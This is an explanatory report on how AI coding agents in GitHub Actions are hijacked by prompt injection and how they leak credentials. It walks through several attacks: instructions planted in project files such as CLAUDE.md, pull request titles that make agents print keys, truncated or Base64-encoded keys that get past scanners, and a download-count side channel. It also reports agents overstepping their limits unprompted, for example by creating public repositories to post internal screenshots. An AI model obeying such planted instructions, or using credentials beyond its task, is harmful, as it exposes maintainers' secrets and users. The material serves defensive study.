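| Gemini CLI Action | 244 | 31 | 12.7% | No |

The pattern suggests that built-in controls help, but it may also reflect people using the three actions for different tasks. TaintAWI probably undercounts the Claude cases, because it looks for outside text that the workflow file passes into the prompt, and the Claude action can fetch such text itself. A maintainer can also switch the control off, and Anthropic's published example for sorting issues, which Isbarov and colleagues tested, allows users without write access.

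Before accounting for access checks, TaintAWI detected 881 workflows with a path from an outsider's text to an agent or script. Maintainers had added an effective check to the workflow itself in only 56 of them.

Wang and colleagues suggest giving the agent only the issue's number and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command. This is worth doing because it keeps a stranger's words out of the maintainer's instructions. But the agent still reads those words, so they belong in the maintainer's list.

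### Instructions in project files

TaintAWI does not look for instructions that arrive in a file. Coding agents read project instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md`, `AGENTS.md` and `GEMINI.md`, in which owners explain how to run the tests or which style to follow. In configuration-file injection, a stranger adds or edits one of these files in a pull request. The checkout step copies it to the runner, and the harness loads it as the owner's instructions before the agent starts the review. The Claude Code Action also includes an instruction for the model to "always read and follow" the file.

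A harness cannot stop trusting these files altogether, because the agent needs the owner's conventions. Maintainers can record which files the harness loads automatically and from which branch. They need to check again after each upgrade, since the set keeps growing. Isbarov and colleagues note that the Gemini program also loads custom commands from files in the repository, and that the Claude action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. They did not test either as an attack route.

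For each test, GitInject created a temporary public repository, installed a real workflow and submitted a contribution containing the attack. The workflow ran on GitHub's machines. GitInject then checked the result through GitHub's API, for example by looking for a token in a public comment, and deleted the repository. For attacks meant to make the agent overlook a flaw, a Gemini model judged the agent's review and the researchers checked each verdict. They ran each attack five times against each model they tried it on. The workflows used Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cline, and all four products were vulnerable to at least one attack that the researchers rated highly severe.

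Two kinds of attack used configuration files. In the first, the file contained instructions for the agent to find a credential and publish it. The second was used to hide a flaw from the reviewer, Claude. The pull request added a security module with a weak comparison of secret tokens, and its instruction file included a statement that a different team reviews such comparisons. Claude left the flaw out of its review but reported it when the file was absent.

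The table below shows how many attacks succeeded against each model.

| Model | Through pull request or issue text | Through a configuration file |
|---|---:|---:|
| claude-sonnet-4-5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| claude-haiku-4-5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| claude-opus-4-7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| gpt-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| gpt-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
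| gemini-3-flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| gemini-3.1-pro-preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models resisted every attack in the text column, but only two resisted every attack in the configuration files. The columns contain different sets of attacks, so sending the same instructions both ways gives better evidence. Isbarov and colleagues made 14 such comparisons with the seven models that had obeyed a configuration file. In ten, the attack worked from the file but failed from the pull request's description. In the other four, it worked from both. For instance, the Gemini models never revealed their model key when the instructions were in the description, but did so in every run when they were in `GEMINI.md`.

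The researchers repeated the two Claude attacks on GitLab and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Delivery through `CLAUDE.md` succeeded in all five runs of both attacks on both platforms, as it had on GitHub. Delivery through the description failed every time on GitHub and GitLab. On Hugging Face, the attack using the description to steal the token succeeded in all five runs, and the one using it to hide the flaw succeeded in one of five. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent gives a description the same authority as the owner's instructions, but they did not check. They wrote the GitLab and Hugging Face workflows themselves, so we cannot tell from these results whether GitLab's own agent product is vulnerable.

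### Whether newer models solve the problem

Both claude-opus-4-7 and gpt-5.4 withstood attacks that had worked on older models from the same companies. This is a good reason to use a newer model, but it does much less to justify giving the agent access to a production credential.

Isbarov and colleagues calculate that five failures in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to 43.4% (the upper end of a 95% interval). Combining both configuration-file attacks on one model gives ten failures, which lowers the limit to about 28% if the two attacks are equally likely to work. The true rate could be close to zero, but an attacker can try again. If an attack works 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, 20 pull requests give the attacker a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

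The researchers also tried ten rewordings of each attack, but only on claude-sonnet-4-5, where the results did not change. The study therefore doesn't show whether a different wording would have worked on the two models that resisted. The newest Gemini model they tested, gemini-3.1-pro-preview, refused every attack in the text column but followed both configuration files, so newness alone does not explain resistance.

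Anyone who can trigger the agent can spend the project's money, even if the model refuses the malicious instruction. In another GitInject attack, a very long pull request description made the agent do expensive work. A run with claude-opus-4-7 cost the project $1.11 when the model complied and $0.32 when it refused.

### The Rule of Two

A maintainer who cannot be sure that the model will refuse has to ask what would happen if it obeyed. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a test. In one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

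- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, Meta wants a person to approve the agent's actions, or another reliable check to be in place. The rule draws on the "lethal trifecta", programmer Simon Willison's name for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Meta's rule is broader because it also covers an agent's ability to make changes. An agent that can push code but cannot send data anywhere falls outside the trifecta but could still do serious damage. Microsoft recommends the Rule of Two for AI workflows on GitHub.

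Here is how it applies to the website project's review workflow, an issue labeller and an agent that writes and publishes release notes:

| Workflow | Untrusted input | Sensitive access | Changes or outside communication | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website review | Yes, the stranger's pull request | Yes, the deployment key and model key | Yes, public comments and internet access | Fails |
| Issue labeller with two jobs | Yes, the issue | Yes, the model key | No, if the project restricts both the agent's connections and the labels | Passes on those conditions |
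| Release notes | Depends on what the agent reads | Yes, the publishing key | Yes, it publishes a release | Passes only with trusted input |

Moving the website's upload to another job would take the deployment key away from the agent, but the agent would still hold the model key and could still post comments. A maintainer could instead approve each run before it starts. Isbarov and colleagues point out that this stops an attack only when the maintainer refuses the run; once the run starts, the agent is as exposed as before. Approval in advance is enough only if the maintainer has read the whole contribution, including hidden comments and instruction files. Otherwise someone has to approve the agent's actions before it takes them, and Meta warns that people may confirm such requests without checking them.

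The labeller passes the test if its agent can contact only the model provider and `apply-labels` accepts only known labels, and only for the issue that started the run. An agent that passes can still give wrong answers. An issue's author may talk the labeller into applying the wrong label, or someone may talk a review agent into overlooking a flaw.

Outside contributors may be able to steer the release workflow, although it looks safest because only a maintainer can start it. Release notes usually summarise merged pull requests, and outside contributors wrote many of the titles and descriptions. If the agent reads them while it holds the publishing key, the workflow fails the test, as the website review does.

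## How a hijacked agent leaks a secret

An outsider can steal a credential through an agent only if four things happen. The outsider's instruction has to get into the text the model reads. The agent has to reach the credential, for example in a variable, a file or the memory of another process. It has to produce output that contains the credential, perhaps in altered form. Finally, the outsider has to collect that output.

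Blocking any one of these four stages stops the theft, so a project needs only one stage where the defence holds no matter what the attacker writes. In the cases below, most defences held only against the kind of attack their designers had expected.

| Case | Instruction arrives in | Agent reaches the credential through | Output | Outsider collects it from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment and Control: Claude | Pull request title | A list of running processes | A "security finding" | Public comment or job log |
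| Comment and Control: Gemini | Issue title and comments | Its own environment | The key as plain text | Public comment |
| Comment and Control: Copilot | Hidden part of an issue | The environment of a neighbouring process | An encoded file | Pull request |
| Microsoft's test of Claude Code | Issue or pull request text | The file-reading tool | The key without its first characters | Comment, log or web request |
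| Novee's last route through Claude Code | Issue text | Anything the agent can read | A pattern of web requests | Public download counts |
| Cline | Issue title | A build cache shared with the release job | A publishing token | Probably a direct connection |

Researchers demonstrated the first five. In the Cline case, an intruder published an unauthorised release, although nobody has shown how they first got in.

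### Comment and Control

*Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, April 2026) describes attacks on three agents that run in GitHub Actions. "Comment and control" is a play on "command and control", the usual term for the server through which an attacker directs hacked machines. In Guan's attacks, both the instructions and the stolen credentials travelled through GitHub, so no such server was needed.

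Claude Code Security Review is an Anthropic action that has Claude look for vulnerabilities in a pull request. Its harness pasted the pull request's title straight into the prompt as material to review, then started Claude with no limits on its tools and with all of the job's environment variables. Guan wrote a title that told Claude to run commands, including one that listed the running processes and their environment variables. Claude returned the result as a security finding, and the harness posted it as a comment containing the model key and the job token. The same text appeared in the job's log, where a thief could read it without leaving a trace in the pull request's discussion.

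Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity and told Guan that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". The company blocked the program that lists processes and added a warning to the documentation. Guan objects that an agent can get the same information by reading files. He believes the attack would still work with different wording but did not attempt a full bypass after the fix, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

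Google's Gemini CLI Action put an issue's title, body and comments into the prompt alongside its safety instructions, and relied on the model to tell them apart. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* explains that Guan added a fake section of "trusted content" below the real material. Gemini then published its own model key in a public comment. Google responded by adding more safety instructions to the prompt, SecurityWeek reports, but left the agent's tools unchanged. The fix therefore still relies on the model to distinguish Google's text from a stranger's.

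GitHub's Copilot Agent, which opens pull requests to solve issues assigned to it, had more protection. GitHub removed sensitive variables from the environment of the agent's shell commands, scanned its commits for secrets, and used a firewall to limit the addresses the agent could contact. Guan got past all three layers in one attack, but it required a maintainer to assign the issue to Copilot without noticing the instructions Guan had hidden in an HTML comment.

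Each layer had a gap:

- GitHub had filtered only the shell's environment. The agent's main process and the process that runs its additional tools still had every variable, and a shell command could read them.
- The scanner searched for the characters with which GitHub tokens begin. Copilot had followed an instruction to encode its output in Base64, so those characters no longer appeared.
- The firewall had to allow connections to GitHub, because that is where Copilot delivers its work. The encoded file left the runner in an ordinary pull request.

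The file was 158 KB long and, once decoded, contained four credentials. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan then submitted the filter's code, recovered from the Copilot program, to prove that GitHub had meant to prevent such leaks. GitHub reopened the report, called the exposure a "previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was looking for ways to restrict it further. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* adds that GitHub's March 2026 roadmap for Actions included narrower access to secrets and an outbound firewall, both still at the planning stage.

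A stranger could use the Claude attack only against a project that gives secrets to pull requests from forks, for instance through `pull_request_target`. The Gemini and Copilot attacks don't have this limit because they start from GitHub issues.

Anthropic received Guan's report in October 2025, but according to The Next Web, none of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE number, the identifier that automated vulnerability scanners rely on. Projects that had pinned their agent to an older version may therefore never have heard about the problem.

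### A sandbox around only one tool

Anthropic's more widely used Claude Code Action had stronger protection for shell commands, which Anthropic had treated as the danger. When a workflow let people without write access start it, the action automatically ran those commands in a sandbox and removed secrets from their environment. In June 2026, Microsoft reported that the sandbox did not cover the tool Claude uses to read files. The tool ran inside the harness's process, so it could read the model key from that process's environment file under `/proc`.

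To get the key out, the researchers still had to get past Claude, which was likely to refuse to print something that looked like an Anthropic key, and GitHub's secret scanner, which would have redacted it. They described the task as a compliance review and asked for the key without its first few characters. Claude complied, the scanner found no match, and anyone who knows how Anthropic keys begin could restore the missing part. An attacker might collect the result through comments, web requests or full output in the log, depending on what the workflow allows. In a public repository, the attacker can check this by reading the workflow file.

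Microsoft ran this test in its own lab and reported it to Anthropic on 29 April. Six days later, Anthropic released version 2.1.128 of Claude Code, in which the file-reading tool blocks access to several sensitive files under `/proc`, however the request is worded. This is better than another safety instruction because it does not depend on the model's judgement. However, it covers only those files, and the harness still holds the key.

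The research began after Microsoft noticed people trying prompt injection in public repositories. In one case, an outsider's issue led an agent to open a pull request that added hidden code to a documentation site. If a maintainer had merged it, the code would have stolen login sessions from the site's visitors. The agent did not need access to any credentials, because the theft would have happened later, in the visitors' browsers. Microsoft believes the outsider was using a copy of the project to test which instructions work.

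### Patches that moved the boundary

Elad Meged of Novee Security, which builds AI agents for security testing, attacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in their makers' own public repositories. He used the makers' default configurations. Meged chose these companies so that nobody could blame the results on inexperience with agents, according to *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, an attendee's notes on his talk at the Black Hat security conference in August. Underhill (2026) writes in *Black Hat 2026* that a single untrusted GitHub issue could compromise a workflow.

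Meged found a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic fixed it, and he studied the fix to see what now counted as safe. He says in Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* that this showed him exactly where to look next. After several rounds he was still recovering secrets, by then through a route with "no outbound connection to an attacker, no writes, no logs".

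Anthropic disclosed a flaw of this kind on 23 June. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry in the catalogue of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains that Claude Code's web tool was pre-approved to access every page on `huggingface.co`. Anthropic had assumed the site was safe because it was reputable, even though anyone can create a repository there. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files as downloads, and the repository's owner can see the totals. A hijacked agent could encode a secret in its choice of files to request, and the thief could decode it from the counts. These requests also bypassed the maintainer's restrictions on the agent's tools.

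Anthropic closed this route in version 2.1.163. A project that had upgraded only to 2.1.128, to fix the file-reading flaw, was still exposed. According to GitLab's copy of the advisory, which credits Novee, users with automatic updates had already received the fix. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), listed no known exploitation on the day of publication.

Google's advisory of 24 April, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), has the maximum severity score of 10.0. It credits Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security and covers two flaws. One was that Gemini CLI, when run unattended, automatically trusted its working folder and loaded settings from it. That is reasonable on a developer's own computer, but on a runner the folder may contain a stranger's pull request, whose settings could lead to code running on the machine.

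The other flaw was that Gemini CLI, in the mode that runs tools without asking for approval, ignored the details of the maintainer's list of permitted tools. Permission for one harmless command therefore became permission for any command. Google had recommended a strict list for workflows that sort issues from the public, but the restriction had no effect in this mode.

Version 0.39.1 enforces the list and requires maintainers to mark a folder as trusted before Gemini CLI loads its settings. For workflows that handle untrusted input, Google tells maintainers to harden the workflow before marking the folder as trusted, but they can still trust a folder they shouldn't. According to the advisory, some existing workflows may fail silently after the upgrade. Google's action normally fetches the latest version of the program, so the projects most at risk are those that pinned an old one. Corgea's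 *Gemini CLI* lists the same flaws under CVE-2026-12537, an identifier those projects' scanners can look for.

OpenAI's Codex runs in a sandbox that protects a fixed list of paths. When several stages of a workflow share a workspace, one stage can leave something outside those paths that the next stage treats as trusted. Separating an agent from a later, more privileged stage therefore gives little protection if both use the same folder. Help Net Security describes no specific change by OpenAI and reports stolen secrets only from Anthropic's pipeline.

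Meged concludes that the prompt injection merely delivered the attack and that the vulnerabilities were in the harness. A harness might approve a command because the command only reads data, then publish the output by default. Either decision could be sensible alone, but together they leak whatever the command read. He wants harnesses to check again when something uses the output, instead of relying on an earlier approval.

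### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding agent. On 21 December 2025 its developers added a workflow in which Claude answered new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the workflow, and Claude could run shell commands. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of what followed, Rizwan (2026) compares this to giving every GitHub user shell access.

The developers had limited the damage that this job could do directly. Its token could read the repository and write to issues but could not push code, and the only other secret in the job was the model key. The publishing tokens were in a separate workflow that released a test version every night. This arrangement relied on a job with few permissions being unable to affect a job with many.

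But both jobs ran on the default branch and so shared its build cache, which a job can write to even if its workflow file never mentions caching. The nightly release loaded its dependencies from there. Adnan Khan, in *Clinejection*, explains how an outsider could use this:

1. The outsider opens an issue whose title persuades Claude to install a package containing the outsider's code.
2. That code cannot overwrite existing cache entries, and the job token has no permission to delete them. It can fill the cache with junk until the total exceeds 10 GB, at which point GitHub removes the entries that have gone unused the longest.
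3. The code saves altered dependencies under the names that the nightly release will look for.
4. The release workflow starts at about 2 a.m. UTC, loads the altered files and runs the outsider's code beside the publishing tokens.

This is called cache poisoning, and it became easier a month before Cline added the workflow. GitHub used to remove excess cache entries only once every 24 hours, but since 20 November 2025 it has removed them immediately, so one short job can complete the second and third steps.

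The tokens for Cline's nightly release gave the same publishing access as those for its production release. The two marketplaces for editor extensions tie a token to the publisher, and Cline published both versions under the same identity. The npm registry can limit a token to one package, but Cline used the same package for both releases. The production workflow did not load anything from the cache, but this did not protect production releases, because the nightly tokens could publish them too.

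Khan tested the first step in a copy of the repository, where Claude Opus 4.5 obeyed every time. He reported the problem on 1 January and tried several more times to reach the company. The company acted only after he published his findings on 9 February, removing the workflow within 30 minutes and starting to replace its credentials.

By then somebody else had probably gained access to Cline's build pipeline. Several nightly releases had failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way typical of a cache-poisoning tool Khan had published. On 10 February an anonymous emailer told Khan that they had working tokens for npm and one of the extension marketplaces. He passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked all the tokens.

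Cline's exposed npm token still worked because someone had deleted the wrong one. The npm page that Cline checked afterwards showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, an unknown person used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The release was identical to the previous one except for an instruction to install OpenClaw, another AI agent, on the user's machine. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the right token.

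It is still uncertain whether the intruder came in through the issue workflow. Khan calls it the most obvious path but says the first step is unclear, and Rizwan explains what an attacker could have done but does not trace what this one did. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states as fact that the intruder exploited the same flaw. The failed nightly runs make that likely, but the published evidence does not establish it.

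The release did limited harm to users. StepSecurity estimated that people downloaded it about 4,000 times, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*, and Microsoft saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. Rizwan says that Cline delivered no malicious code, since OpenClaw is a legitimate project. OSV's public database entry *MAL-2026-1380* (2026) nonetheless classifies the release as malicious, which seems fairer because it installed an agent without users' consent. Cline's code editor extensions were unaffected, and its audit found no other unauthorised releases.

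Cline has since dropped the issue agent and stopped using caches in workflows that publish software. It replaced its stored npm token with identity federation, and its staff must now test that an old credential has stopped working before treating it as revoked.

### Why filters miss an altered secret

A secret scanner compares text with known patterns. Suppose every key from a provider consists of the same seven characters followed by 40 random ones. The fixed opening makes the key easy to recognise, but a thief can remove it to avoid detection and add it back later because everyone knows it. Base64 encoding also hides the key from the scanner by changing every character, and anyone can reverse it.

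A vendor can teach its scanner to decode Base64 and to recognise keys whose first characters are missing. But an agent can follow almost any rule a person can describe, such as reversing the key or replacing each character with a word, so the thief only has to pick a rule the scanner doesn't cover. If the vendor flagged every long random-looking string instead, the scanner would also flag the commit identifiers and file checksums that fill ordinary build output, and maintainers would soon ignore the warnings.

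Text scanning cannot catch a leak through the Hugging Face route because the agent never writes the secret down, even in encoded form. The agent conveys it only through the pattern of its requests, each of which is for an ordinary public file.

A model's refusal to print keys can fail in the same way if it depends on recognising the key, as the compliance review in Microsoft's test showed. Scanners, like log masking, are still useful against accidental leaks.

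### Whether layers and patches raise the cost

The usual argument for layered defences is that each layer makes an attack harder, even if none is perfect. Microsoft comes close to this argument when it recommends strict instructions in the system prompt, the operator's standing orders to the model, as an extra layer that will "block simple exploits". It also warns that a determined attacker may get past such layers.

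A single pull request title was enough to compromise Claude Code Security Review, which had almost no defences. Copilot had three additional layers of defence, and the attack on it required hidden text, an encoded file and a maintainer's help. Microsoft's researchers gave an AI model access to a runner and let it search for flaws in Claude Code Action, but an hour of automated work produced nothing useful. They succeeded after supplying the source code and directing the model's analysis themselves. Meged says Anthropic's fixes "weren't inadequate or lazy", since each one closed the hole he had reported.

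But the first person to find an attack does much of this work. Later attackers can copy the method, and in Cline's case they could also download a tool that automated the cache poisoning. Patches can also make later attacks harder to detect. Meged told Help Net Security that this happened with his attacks in each round, because Anthropic had closed the noisier routes. He also thinks that paying a bounty for each bug encourages a vendor to consider the matter settled while the underlying exposure remains.

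Maintainers should still install these patches quickly, because known attacks are the easiest to repeat. How much to rely on the patches depends on which secrets the agent's job can reach. If the only secret is a model key with a low spending limit, patches that make theft slow and awkward may be enough. A publishing key needs stronger protection, because one theft can put an attacker's code on the machine of everyone who installs the next release.

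## Leaks and misuse without an attacker

An agent can expose a credential even when nobody is trying to steal it. Suppose the website project's upload keeps failing and a maintainer asks the agent to find out why. The agent may disclose the deployment key by printing it to check that it arrived intact, or by pasting it into a test script and committing the script. An agent can also misuse a key without disclosing it. If the job token doesn't permit something the task seems to need, the agent may use the deployment key instead, although nobody authorised it to.

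Training a model to resist prompt injection does little to prevent either failure, because the only instructions in these cases come from the maintainer. A secret scanner may catch a disclosed key, but it can't detect an agent misusing a key, because the key never appears in the agent's output.

### How secrets get into an agent's output

Agents sometimes write debugging statements that print secrets they have retrieved, and they sometimes cache credentials for longer than intended, according to GitGuardian's *AI Agents Security for Developers*. Agents may also copy insecure practices from a project's existing code, such as writing passwords directly into it.

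Some developers put secrets into instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md`. Radware's *The New .env* points out that the harness loads these files automatically, so the agent receives the secrets without looking for them. The secrets could then appear in anything the agent writes.

The best-measured leak comes from the way Claude Code saves command approvals. Claude Code asks before it runs most shell commands, and if a developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves a rule in `.claude/settings.local.json`, a file in the project folder. The rule may be a pattern, such as one that covers every command beginning with `npm test`, but it is often the exact command, including any password the command contained.

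Claude Code tries to keep this file out of Git. However, GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* explains that Claude Code adds the exclusion to the developer's personal Git settings, not to the project's `.gitignore`. A colleague who clones the project doesn't get the exclusion, and it has no effect on a file that someone has already committed.

### What Apiiro found

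The security company Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories for this file between 1 and 3 November 2026. It found 104,185 copies, of which 1,122 (about 1.1%) held at least one real secret, according to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*. More than a third of the secrets gave direct access to a database. Others included 43 SSH logins, some for the root account, and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud. Apiiro saw the same behaviour with Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic's current models, and attributed it to Claude Code itself. A better model would therefore fix the problem only if it stopped putting secrets into commands.

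Several companies have counted these leaks, and their totals differ mainly because they searched different places and periods. Lakera, a security firm owned by Check Point, searched packages on the npm registry. GitGuardian counted leaks in everything uploaded to GitHub since January 2025, including files that developers later deleted.

| Who counted | What the count covers | Secrets found | How many worked |
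|---|---|---|---|
| Apiiro | Settings files public on GitHub in early November 2026 | 1,379 in 1,122 files | Unknown, but one owner confirmed a live key |
| Apiiro | The same, plus older versions, shared settings files and saved chat transcripts | 2,539 in 1,994 repositories | Unknown |
| GitGuardian | Settings files uploaded to GitHub from January 2025 to 7 November 2026 | 31,088 in 23,276 repositories | 5,343 when detected |
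| Lakera | Settings files in about 46,500 npm packages, April 2026 | 33 files with credentials, in 30 packages | All, according to TechTalks |

The Lakera row is based on TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026). GitGuardian's figures come from Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026), which also reports that monthly leaks fell from 12,535 in April 2026 to 959 in October. GitGuardian says it does not know what changed.

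The scanners gitleaks and TruffleHog missed many of these secrets. Of the 1,122 files, gitleaks flagged 564, TruffleHog flagged 643, and both missed 215. Unlike the secrets in the attacks described earlier, these were not disguised, but a database password typed after a command-line option can be an ordinary word that matches no known key format.

### What a co-author credit proves

In 539 of the 1,105 repositories where Apiiro found secrets in the settings file, Claude co-authored a commit that changed the file. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* takes this to mean that Claude itself committed many of the exposed files.

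That may be true, but the credit line in the commit message suggests only that Claude had some part in the commit. It does not show whether Claude or the developer chose which files to include, or whether either knew that one contained a password. A commit that changed the file may also not be the one that added the secret. Since a developer can delete the credit line, Claude may have worked on some of the other 566 repositories too.

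Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, blamed the developers. He argued that Claude Code excludes the file from Git when creating it, so people must have created the exposed copies by hand and checked them in. GitGuardian disputes this. Infobae reports that GitGuardian reviewed about 3,000 occurrences, and in every one the secret was inside a rule with the exact form the permission prompt writes.

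This is good evidence that Claude Code wrote the rules, though it doesn't show who committed the files. GitLab's explanation of the exclusion further weakens Cherny's inference, because a file that Claude Code created and excluded on one laptop may not be excluded elsewhere. Cherny also said Anthropic was looking into ways to prevent the leaks, including basic secret scanning.

### Whether agents leak more often than people

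GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports a leak rate of 3.2% for Claude Code's commits, compared with 1.5% for all public GitHub commits made in 2025. It covers 1.94 billion commits and identifies Claude Code's by a co-author line containing Anthropic's email address. It detects secrets using both known patterns and machine learning.

In the same report's monthly figures, Claude Code's rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate. By December it had fallen to 13 per 1,000, level with the human rate. The yearly average of 32 per 1,000 is higher than even the August peak, so the monthly and yearly figures presumably measure slightly different things. "Twice as often" therefore describes 2025 only roughly, and does not describe December.

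Even the rough doubling is hard to attribute to the agent alone. For much of the year, Claude Code's commits contained about twice as many lines as other commits, so the leak rate per line may have been similar. New programmers may also have been more likely both to use an agent and to leak a key. GitGuardian writes that the gap "should not be read as a simple tool failure", since developers decide what to push.

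GitGuardian sells secret detection and promotes its products in the report, so it has a reason to make the problem look large. But it also published the December figure, which weakens its headline. For someone setting up a pipeline, the leak rate matters more than the comparison with people. At 13 secrets per 1,000 commits, an agent that makes 300 commits a month would leak about four secrets a month. The figure for a given project could be far lower, because it depends on whether the agent can access any secrets.

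### Agents that publish screenshots

The clearest evidence of agents going beyond their task involves screenshots. Developers often ask an agent to prove that a user interface change works. GitHub lets people attach images to a pull request only through the browser, but coding agents work from the command line. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* describes how some agents worked around this limit by putting the images in public repositories.

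Researchers at Glow Labs found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations. At one manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, a developer asked an agent to verify a fix to an internal billing screen. The agent created a public repository in the developer's personal GitHub account and posted the screenshots there, including a utility company's billing records. The security team did not notice because the repository was outside the company's GitHub organisation. The images were still online when Glow Labs contacted the company.

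Glow Labs reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code and the Opus 5 model, on a test version of Minesweeper. The agent could not attach screenshots from the private repository and reasoned that they had to be hosted elsewhere. Without any outsider steering it, it used its login to create a public repository for them.

The incident made private images public and was also an unauthorised use of a credential. The developer had logged in to GitHub so that the agent could work on the project, and the agent used that login to open a public repository in the developer's name. The login was already available to the agent. Searching through files for a stronger credential would go further, and Glow Labs' findings are not evidence that agents do that.

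The 13,000 images came from fewer than 13,000 decisions by agents. At about a third of the organisations, developers ran gitshot, an open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code review. At several large organisations, the agent had found the tool by itself, but elsewhere a person may have installed it. One agent's workaround can evidently become routine before anyone reviews it. At one software vendor, posting screenshots publicly became standard practice. More than a dozen agents there saved the method as a skill, a set of instructions that an agent can reuse, and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings within a week.

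### What changes on a runner

Most of this evidence comes from developers' own machines. The "don't ask again" leak depends on a person approving a command, and nobody is there to do that on an unattended runner. A hosted runner also starts without the settings file that has built up on a developer's laptop. But if someone has committed that file, the checkout step copies it to the runner, where the agent can read every password in it.

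An agent that puts a password into a command on a laptop can do the same on a runner, where the command may end up in a log, a commit or a review comment. Apiiro advises developers to refer to a secret by the name of its environment variable instead of typing its value. On a runner, this keeps the value out of the recorded command, although the agent can still read the variable.

Packaging can spread a secret further. GitGuardian found 613 secrets from these settings files in public images on Docker Hub, a site that distributes packaged software, and a single Cloudflare token appeared in 559 versions of one image. Pplware's *Claude Code está a expor passwords e chaves secretas no GitHub* explains that Docker's copy instruction takes files from the working folder without checking Git's local exclusions. Likewise, if an agent saves a key in a temporary file during a build job and a later step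 packages the folder, the project may publish the key even though nobody committed it.

An agent may find the same secret in several places on a build runner. GitGuardian analysed data from 6,943 machines infected by Shai-Hulud 2, malware that collects credentials, and 59% of them were build runners. On average, each live secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. That average includes laptops, which may be more cluttered, so it may overstate the number of copies on a fresh runner. Still, an agent may have access to a key even after a maintainer removes it from one file.

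An agent on a laptop can usually use everything the developer is logged in to. On a hosted runner, it can use only what the job supplies, so a maintainer can give it far less access. But no one watches the agent work there, so a maintainer may learn of a mistake only after the job has finished.

### Limiting what the credential permits

Glow Labs recommends configuring agents so that they cannot work unattended. This may suit laptops, but build runners are meant to work unattended. A maintainer can instead give the agent a rule, such as "never publish anything outside the repository". The rule will probably prevent some accidents, but it relies on the model to recognise that an unfamiliar workaround breaks it.

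A credential's permissions do not depend on the model's judgement. Suppose the agent from the billing case ran in a private repository's build job and held only the job token. That token works only in its own repository, so the agent could not use it to create a public repository in an employee's account. If the token had write access, the agent could put the screenshots on a branch of the private repository, where only people who already had access would see them. If the maintainer had instead given the job a broad personal access token, the agent might have been able to repeat the original leak.

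Developers often give agents broad permissions. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* warns that an agent with automatic approval and a developer's full permissions can write to any file, change the CI configuration and push branches. OWASP is mainly concerned with what an attacker could do through such an agent, but the agent could do the same things without an attacker, by misunderstanding a task or overstepping to finish it. In each case, the credential's permissions limit the damage the agent can do.

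Narrow permissions limit the harm from disclosure too, but a maintainer cannot make every credential harmless. The website project's deployment key must be able to replace the live site, so it should not be in the agent's job.

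## Replacing stored keys with credentials issued for one job

With identity federation, the website project would not have to store a deployment key. Each job would prove which repository it belongs to and receive a credential that soon expires.

Google Cloud introduced the practice in 2021 under the name workload identity federation, according to *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026). The paper describes it as an emerging pattern among cloud vendors rather than a single standard. Names and settings differ between providers, but the steps of the exchange are much the same.

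### How a job gets its credential

Suppose the website project moves its site to Amazon's cloud, AWS. The owner first registers GitHub in the AWS account as an issuer of identities. The owner then creates a role, which is a set of permissions that a job can borrow, and allows it to replace the site's files. The role has a trust rule, a list of conditions that a job must meet to use it. From then on, every deployment goes like this:

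1. A step in the job asks GitHub for an identity token and names the service the token is for. GitHub refuses unless the job has the `id-token: write` permission.
2. GitHub returns a signed document containing facts about the job, known as claims.
3. The job sends this token to AWS, along with the name of the role it wants.
4. AWS fetches GitHub's public signing keys from a fixed address, as Datadog explains, and uses them to check the signature. It also checks the issuer and the expiry time, and compares the audience and subject with the trust rule.
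5. If everything matches, AWS returns temporary credentials for the role.

According to *AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*, AWS's reference page for this exchange, the caller needs no AWS credentials. The project can therefore delete its stored key, but a thief who has the identity token needs nothing else to make the exchange.

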